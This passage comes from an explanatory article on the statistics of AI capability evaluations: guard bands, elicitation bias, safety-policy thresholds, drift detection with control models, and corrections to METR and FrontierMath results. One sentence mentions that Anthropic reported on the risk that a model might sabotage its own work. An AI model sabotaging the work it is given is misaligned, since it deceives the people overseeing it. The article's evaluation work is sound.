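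These figures apply when the choice of tasks is the only source of error. Variation that affects a whole run also adds to the standard error, as do a judge's preferences, which more tasks can't average out.

### Guard bands and unequal costs

The gap between the threshold and the score needed to report "below" is called a guard band. With 100 tasks, it is 8.2 points wide:

guard band = 1.645 × standard error

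The multiplier of 1.645 limits misses to 5% for a model exactly at the threshold. But a miss may do far more harm than a false alarm, which here means adding safeguards to a model that doesn't need them. If a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm, the team should report "below" only when:

probability that the model is at or above the threshold < 1 / (1 + k)

The multiplier follows from this probability if, before the test, the team thought all true scores near the threshold about equally likely. For a test of 100 tasks:

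| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Guard band (points) | Score needed to report "below 50%" | False alarms for a model with a true score of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | Under 50.0% | 2% |
| 4 times | 4.2 | Under 45.8% | 12% |
| 19 times | 8.2 | Under 41.8% | 36% |
| 99 times | 11.6 | Under 38.4% | 63% |

The usual 5% rule therefore implies that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A team that considers a miss 99 times as bad needs a wider guard band, and will then add unnecessary safeguards for most models with a true score of 40%. With 1,080 tasks, the guard band for the same ratio would be only 3.5 points.

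Someone has to choose the cost ratio, because it can't be determined from the test data. This calculation also treats all misses as equally harmful, although missing a model far above the threshold would probably be worse than missing one just above it.

### Why more tasks don't reduce bias

Suppose weak elicitation lowers every score by 6 points, and the team doesn't know this. A model with a true score of 50% will then average 44%. On the 100-task test, a model is classified as below the threshold if it scores under 41.8%, so this model is wrongly classified about 33% of the time. On the 1,080-task test, the limit is 47.5%, and the model scores under it about 99% of the time. The error is more likely on the larger test because the guard band is narrower but the bias is the same.

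The guard band should therefore include an allowance for bias:

guard band = largest plausible bias + 1.645 × standard error

With a 6-point allowance for bias, the 1,080-task test requires a score under 41.5%, about the same as the 100-task test requires with no allowance. The allowance could come from paired experiments or from recovery on reference models, but both give only rough estimates for an unfamiliar model. If the bias could be 6 points, it makes more sense to spend money on better elicitation than on a thousand more tasks.

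### How safety policies state their thresholds

These calculations all assume a threshold of 50% on a particular test, but developers' safety policies usually set thresholds by describing what a model would be able to do.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards during development as well as before deployment.

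For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the Critical level in more detail. A model reaches it if, given suitable tools and access, it can find new software vulnerabilities and work out attacks on "many well-protected systems" without step-by-step human guidance. This description is specific enough to guide test design, but it includes no number for "many" and no required success rate.

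People have to fill this gap. OpenAI reports in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that evaluation results and expert assessments together led it to conclude in August that it could not rule out the Critical level for its model Astra. After further evaluations, it decided in September that Astra met the threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's management makes the final decisions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the policy says almost nothing about the evaluations themselves. The wording may change, since OpenAI was revising the policy in August, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

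Anthropic's policy sets a numerical threshold for AI research, which its public change log describes as AI compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one (Anthropic, 2026). This could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. An April 2026 update clarified that Anthropic means the former. The two are different measurands because progress also depends on things like computing power, so doubling researchers' productivity might not double the pace. Either way, the number describes the speed of a whole research effort, which no test of a single model measures directly.

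In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold then in force. But it said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also contained something like a guard band. One version allowed deployment under existing safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, without giving a distance. An even older version mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer". In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that current techniques could not predict one with confidence. A numerical guard band is of little use if nobody can measure whether a model is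 outside it.

### Why precision needs a written link

If a policy describes a threshold only in words, nobody can calculate how precise a test has to be, because nobody knows what score corresponds to the threshold. A standard error of 5 percentage points could be small enough if the threshold score is 90% and the model scores 20%, but far too large if the threshold score is 50% and the model scores 45%.

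Suppose experts think that OpenAI's description of the Critical level corresponds to about 50% on some test, with a standard deviation of 8 points. With 100 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so the combined uncertainty is √(8² + 5²) = 9.4 points. With 1,080 tasks, the combined uncertainty is 8.1 points, only about 14% lower. Having experts work out which tasks the description covers would probably help more.

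One reason to keep scores out of a policy is that tests change quickly, and a threshold tied to one benchmark can become outdated. Anthropic's first policy specified placeholder tasks for its test of autonomy. When Anthropic replaced them with tasks it considered better, it was unclear whether the company also had to amend the policy. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping a description of the threshold in the policy and publishing, before each evaluation, which scores on the current test would count as reaching that threshold.

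*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, says that OpenAI wants developers to agree on thresholds and to judge when a model reaches one partly by its perplexity. The exact level is still undecided, according to the summary. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and it can be measured very precisely because a test can include millions of words. But someone would still have to show what level of perplexity corresponds to a hazardous ability.

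### Two ways to write the link down

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological capability tests. For full credit, a developer must state which scores would indicate that a worrying capability is present or absent, justify those scores, and say whether it chose them before running the test.

In the paper's invented example, a team registers in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill at troubleshooting laboratory work. Science undergraduates score 60%, and the test is probably much easier than real laboratory work. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence of the skill and would lead to further tests.

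With a cut-off like this, a team can work out the precision it needs. In another of their invented examples, a model averages 47.3%, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. This implies a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the team could report "below 60%" for any score under about 55.6%, and the model passes easily. But the same model scored 68.8% in its best run, and averaged 63.7% with better elicitation (better software around it, more time and the best of five answers). That 16-point gain matters far more here than the standard error, so the rule has to specify which of these results it applies to.

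If the cut-off is a human average, that average has its own error. McCaslin and colleagues give an example in which 15 experts average 62%, with an interval from 51.7% to 72.3%, or a standard error of about 5 points. Evaluators could show that a model is below the true expert average only if it scored under about 52%. Testing more experts would narrow this gap, but running the model more times would hardly help.

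Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025) sets out a different method. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, groups tasks by difficulty and calculates the success rate at each level. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which its success rate falls to a cut-off chosen beforehand, such as 10%. How precise the level is depends on how steeply the curve falls there:

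error in the level ≈ error in the success rate / fall in the success rate per level

If the success rate falls by 20 points per level near the cut-off, an error of 5 points shifts the result by a quarter of a level. If it falls by 4 points per level, the same error shifts the result by 1.25 levels.

Low cut-offs also need many tasks. With ten independent tasks at a level, a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all of them 35% of the time, and the team could place it too low. Distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 5% one, with both error rates at 5%, takes about 290 tasks at that level.

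Irregular also notes that carrying out a threat usually requires a combination of capabilities. If an attack needs three capabilities, and the test for each has an independent 5% chance of missing it, the team would fail to recognise the full combination about 14% of the time. Irregular leaves the connection between capability levels and risk thresholds to later work.

### Two gates that the judges could not pass

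A required precision is also useless if no available test can achieve it. Zhu and Zhang required the judges in their study to reach a median correlation of 0.90 between repeated rankings and 99% exact matches on the next day's replay. The judges reached 0.40 and 78%. Zhu and Zhang counted both results as failures, without lowering the pass marks or switching to a more favourable statistic. But they had set the pass marks without knowing what such a judge could achieve, so the marks couldn't separate good judges from bad ones.

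They recommend three steps for future studies:

- In a small pilot, the team measures the noise and the typical differences between the things it wants to compare.
- It simulates how often good and bad instruments would pass the proposed gate. A good one should pass at least 90% of the time and a bad one at most 10%.
- It fixes the gate only if the simulation shows that it can tell them apart.

For the second gate, a simple calculation can replace the simulation. If each of 100 repeated rankings matches independently with the same probability, the chance that at least 99 match is:

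| True probability of a match | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.805 (one ranking per request, as measured) | About 1 in 100 million |
| 0.95 | 4% |
| 0.98 (five rankings combined, simulated) | 40% |
| 0.99 | 74% |
| 0.999 (nine rankings combined, simulated) | 99.5% |

Single rankings could not pass the gate, but it would work well for nine combined rankings. The combined rankings would nearly always pass, while a judge with a true agreement of 0.95 rarely would. A judge with a true agreement of exactly 0.99 would still fail about a quarter of the time, so a team that considers 0.99 good enough should set the pass mark a little lower or use more requests. Combining answers would not have made the correlation gate workable, because many candidates were tied or nearly tied.

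It seems better to derive the required precision from the decision before using a pilot to check whether the judge can reach it. If the judge can't, the team has to improve the measurement or make a weaker claim. A pilot may also tempt the team to set the requirement at whatever precision the available judge achieves, but this is the state-of-the-art approach again, and that precision may not be enough for the decision.

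## How can drift in an evaluation be noticed?

A pilot shows how precise a test is only at the time of the pilot. The judge, tools or websites behind the score may change before the next model launch, and those changes alone may make a model tested in October look better or worse than one tested in March. Laboratories watch for such changes with internal quality control. They buy a large supply of a stable control material, ideally enough for a year, and measure some of it with every batch of patients' samples. If the control gives its usual reading, they release the patients' results. Otherwise they withhold them and look for the cause.

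The counterpart in an AI evaluation is a control model, an unchanged model that the team re-runs on a schedule.

### The control chart

Laboratories plot the control's readings over time on a Levey-Jennings chart, which has horizontal lines at the mean and at one, two and three SDs on either side. These have to be intermediate-precision SDs, calculated from readings taken over several weeks. If the lines were drawn using a repeatability SD from one afternoon, ordinary variation between days would look like drift.

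The Westgard rules, named after the clinical chemist James Westgard, determine when staff should stop and investigate. The main ones are:

- One result is more than 3 SD from the mean.
- Two results in a row are more than 2 SD from the mean on the same side.
- Ten results in a row are on the same side of the mean.

Suppose a control model has averaged 62% with an SD of 2 points, and the team runs it weekly. The 2 SD lines are at 58% and 66%, and the 3 SD lines at 56% and 68%. Here are two invented sequences:

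| Week | Sudden shift (%) | Slow drift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.0 | 62.5 |
| 2 | 63.5 | 61.5 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 63.0 |
| 4 | 60.5 | 61.5 |
| 5 | 64.0 | 61.0 |
| 6 | 62.0 | 61.5 |
| 7 | 61.5 | 60.5 |
| 8 | 57.5 | 61.0 |
| 9 | 57.0 (alarm) | 60.0 |
| 10 | | 60.5 |
| 11 | | 59.5 |
| 12 | | 60.0 |
| 13 | | 59.0 (alarm) |

In the first sequence, a stricter judge replaces the old one after week 7. The week 8 score is 2.25 SD below the mean, which is not enough for an alarm by itself, but the week 9 score is also beyond 2 SD, and two in a row trigger one. In the second sequence, websites that the tasks depend on stop working one by one. Every score is within 2 SD of the mean, but the ten scores from week 4 to week 13 are all below 62%.

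After an alarm, the team should recheck every model it has tested since the control last looked normal, which in the second sequence could mean two months of results. It shouldn't re-run the control until the score looks right. Zhu and Zhang rule out repeating a measurement until the results agree, and their own practice was stricter. When two copies of their program ran at once and one set of 100 requests grew to 285, they kept the faulty data, disclosed it and repeated the whole day's measurements.

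### The cost of loose rules

A team might prefer a simpler rule that raises an alarm whenever a result is more than 2 SD from the mean. An unchanged control exceeds that limit 4.55% of the time. For a team that runs ten independent evaluations, each with its own control:

chance of at least one false alarm per round = 1 − 0.9545¹⁰ = 37%

With a 3 SD limit, it would be 2.7%. The looser rule does find real changes sooner:

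| Change in the control's true score | Average runs until an alarm, three Westgard rules | Average runs until an alarm, 2 SD rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 220 | 22 |
| 2 points | 16 | 6 |
| 4 points | 4 | 2 |
| 6 points | 2 | 1 |

(These figures assume normally distributed, independent results and a mean and SD that the team knows exactly.)

With weekly runs, the three rules would take about four months to detect a change of 2 points. If the team averaged four runs each week, the SD would fall to 1 point, provided the runs varied independently, and the rules would detect the same change in about four weeks. Detection would take about 16 runs in both cases.

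The ten-in-a-row rule doesn't help the many teams that test only a few models a year. They could instead run the control four times alongside each evaluation and compare the average with that of, say, 20 earlier runs. The difference would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, so a change of more than about 2.2 points would stand out.

### What drifts, and which control catches it

| What changes | How the team can notice |
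|---|---|
| The version of the judge | It has the judge re-grade a stored set of outputs |
| A hosted model behind a fixed name | It sends the model a fixed set of requests and charts the scores |
| Tools and containers | It runs the control model through the whole harness |
| Websites that tasks depend on | It charts the control's scores separately for tasks with and without web access |
| Answers that appear online | It does the same, and searches the transcripts for copied answers |
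| Tasks that leak into training data | It tests new models on newly written tasks |

Separate controls are useful because changes can cancel each other out. If a judge becomes more lenient in the same month that a tool update breaks some tasks, the control model's total score may not change.

A control model can show how much harder the new tasks are, but it can't reveal that the old tasks have leaked into training data, because its training ended before the leak. Suppose it scores 62% on the old tasks and 58% on the new ones, while a recent model scores 80% and 66%. If the added difficulty affects both models equally, it explains about 4 points of the recent model's 14-point drop. The other 10 points suggest that the recent model was trained on the old tasks.

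The control also has to be sensitive to the change. A model that scores 97% can gain at most three points, and a tighter memory limit won't affect the score of a model that uses little memory. Laboratories often use two or more controls at different concentrations, and an evaluator could likewise use a weaker and a stronger model.

Teams can prevent some drift by fixing software versions. The instructions for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, list the exact versions of eight software libraries, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. But the instructions limit the running time of the model's code to 30 seconds on hardware typical of 2025, so a faster machine could finish some calculations that would previously have run out of time.

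### Why a hosted model is a poor control

If a hosted model's score falls by 5 points, the team can't tell whether the test or the model has changed. Some providers return a fingerprint with each reply, a code that is supposed to identify the system behind it. Zhu and Zhang checked whether these codes help, using the same repeated ranking requests with which they had measured replay variation at four providers:

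- Two providers returned no fingerprint.
- One returned 19 different fingerprints in a single day. Rankings with the same fingerprint matched 85% of the time and those with different fingerprints 88%, so the code didn't predict stability.
- One always returned the same detailed fingerprint, which included a software build and a date. This was the provider whose judge still changed about 12% of its rankings.

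The providers' documentation was also wrong about a setting or field in four cases. In one of them, a model exceeded a supposedly hard output limit by a factor of 39.

Zhu and Zhang propose that every evaluation report how well it can identify its model, using three levels:

| Level | What the evaluator can identify | What this supports |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The model's name | A statement about how the service behaved during the test |
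| L1 | A version that the provider has fixed | The weights are the same, but the output may differ because the software around them can change |
| L2 | The evaluator's own copy of the weights, with fixed hardware and software that is designed to make results independent of batch size | Much more stable output, which the evaluator still has to verify |

Their own main experiments were at L0. The test on their own server was at L2, and its rankings still varied with the load.

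A control chart needs a model whose average score and SD stay the same, even if its individual outputs vary, so L2 is good enough if the server load is similar each time. An external evaluator can use an open-weight model for this, and a developer can save one of its own older models. A hosted model can still serve as a second control. If both controls' scores shift, the cause is probably the harness or the judge, while a shift in the hosted model's score alone suggests a change by the provider.

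Providers also withdraw models. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested how consistently eight hosted open models extracted the structure of a prompt. Within ten weeks, the provider had retired four of them, so nobody can repeat the study as specified. Another model had returned no usable answers. Sarkar suspects that a time limit in the study's software caused this, but couldn't check because that model had also been withdrawn. The check would have been easy if the weights had been saved.

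### Bridging an intended change

Laboratories can't avoid every change, because each batch of reagent eventually runs out. Before switching to a new batch, they run a bridging study. Staff measure the same patients' samples with both batches, including some samples near the values that matter for treatment, and compare the average difference with a limit set in advance. They use patients' samples because a control material may react differently to the new batch than patients' samples do.

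For an AI evaluation, the samples are models, and the team runs the same ones on the old and new versions of the test. METR did this in January 2026 when it changed both its tasks and its harness. It replaced its own software, Vivaria, with Inspect, a package from the UK's AI Security Institute. METR ran three models in all four combinations and reported these 50% time horizons, in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, old harness | Old tasks, new harness | New tasks, old harness | New tasks, new harness |
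|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Using both the old and new tasks in both the old and new harnesses lets us separate the effects of the two changes. For o3, the new harness lowered the horizon by 17% on the old tasks but hardly changed it on the new ones. The new tasks raised it in both harnesses. The 95% interval for each horizon is wide, partly because it allows for a different choice of tasks. A paired comparison on the same tasks is more sensitive, and it showed that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old harness.

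METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for the new version, partly because some were no longer available. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, so no single conversion factor can link the old series to the new one. The estimated doubling time since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and considers the better suite worth a slight change in what it estimates. A laboratory would normally reject a reagent lot that changed results this much, but METR was deliberately changing part of its measurand.

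### METR's correction of March 2026

METR's correction on 3 March affected only the calculation. When fitting the curve behind each time horizon, METR's software had maximised:

10 × log-likelihood − slope²

The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the data. The second term is a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so its horizon came out too long. Horizons for weak models tended to come out too short, and those for models in between changed less.

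METR reports that removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon had been estimated at about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours, according to AIgazine. METR's corrected figure is just under 12 hours. The difference is small compared with the interval, but the error raised the estimates for all the strongest models and so exaggerated recent progress. At the 89-day doubling time METR estimated in January, a 20% cut is equivalent to about a month of progress.

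METR could apply both formulas to every run, so the comparison contained no run-to-run noise. It published the old and corrected horizons of all the models in one chart. METR also lists the correction in a public log and links to the raw data and analysis code, so others can repeat the calculation.

A control chart would not have found this mistake, because it compares new results with old ones, and the old results contained the same error. Even when METR removed the penalty, the score of a control model of moderate ability might have changed too little to raise an alarm.

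### Epoch AI's corrected problems

Epoch AI's correction changed the tasks themselves. On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (the hardest) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems before | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
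| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Unchanged | 172 | 31 |
| Problems after | 295 | 43 |

Epoch AI kept the page for the first version of FrontierMath online. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects posts about the update, reports that Epoch AI calculated new scores for a selection of notable earlier models. Readers can compare the two versions using the models that have scores on both. Those models' scores generally rose, while their rankings stayed broadly similar.

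The rise is unlikely to be the same for every model. Suppose a third of the old problems were impossible to get right because the stored answer was wrong. A model that can solve 60% of sound problems would have scored 40% on the old version, and one that can solve 9% would have scored 6%. Correcting the answers would add 20 points to the first model's score and 3 to the second's, without changing their order. Someone who compares an old score with a new one could mistake the increase for progress.

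The 203 unchanged problems could link scores from before and after the update more directly. A model's score on them should stay the same, apart from run-to-run variation, so any larger change would have to come from the harness or the model. Publishing scores on this subset would also allow comparisons with models that have since been withdrawn, if Epoch AI has their old results for each problem.

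### Comparing testing organisations

A laboratory whose control chart is perfectly steady can still read 10% higher than every other laboratory. To find such differences, laboratories take part in external quality assessment, in which an organiser sends many of them the same sample. The PSA-free sample from the College of American Pathologists was an example. The organiser usually scores each laboratory like this:

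z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / SD allowed between laboratories

A z-score beyond 2 in either direction is a warning, and one beyond 3 requires action. The assigned value may come from a reference method, but it is often the average of the participants' results, which could all be wrong in the same way.

The closest AI counterpart is the joint testing by the international network of AI safety institutes. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise, in 2024, on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. It tested the model's general academic knowledge, whether it made up claims about a supplied text, and its performance in several languages. The organisers concluded that small differences in method, and in how testers had optimised the model to run, could affect the results. Later exercises covered agents and more languages.

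Such exercises could also produce a reproducibility SD. Suppose five organisations each run the same model three times. Their averages have an SD of 4 points, and repeated runs within one organisation have an SD of 2:

variance between organisations = 4² − 2² / 3 = 14.7

reproducibility SD = √(14.7 + 2²) = 4.3 points

Two single runs by different organisations would then differ by more than 12 points (1.96 × √2 × 4.3) about one time in twenty. Five organisations give only a rough estimate, so the network would need more participants or several rounds. It could also have every participant grade the same stored set of outputs to show how much of the difference comes from grading.

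Scores can also differ because of the company hosting the model. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes how Epoch AI ran one open model, GLM-4.6, through 15 hosting companies. On the same science questions, the model scored around 80% with the best hosts and below 40% with the worst. With 198 questions, chance accounts for only about 3 points. If 80% is the right value and 3 points the allowed SD, the worst hosts have a z-score beyond −13. Epoch AI did all the testing, so these differences come from the hosts. Participants in a joint exercise should run the same copy of the weights themselves, or at least use the same host, before they attribute a difference to their methods.

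NIST's 2026 programme has a different purpose from external quality assessment, in which different testers evaluate the same model. It compares models on the same sequestered data, which the organisers keep from developers so that the tasks can't leak into training. Its results can show which model does better on unseen tasks, but not how far another organisation's score for the same model would differ.
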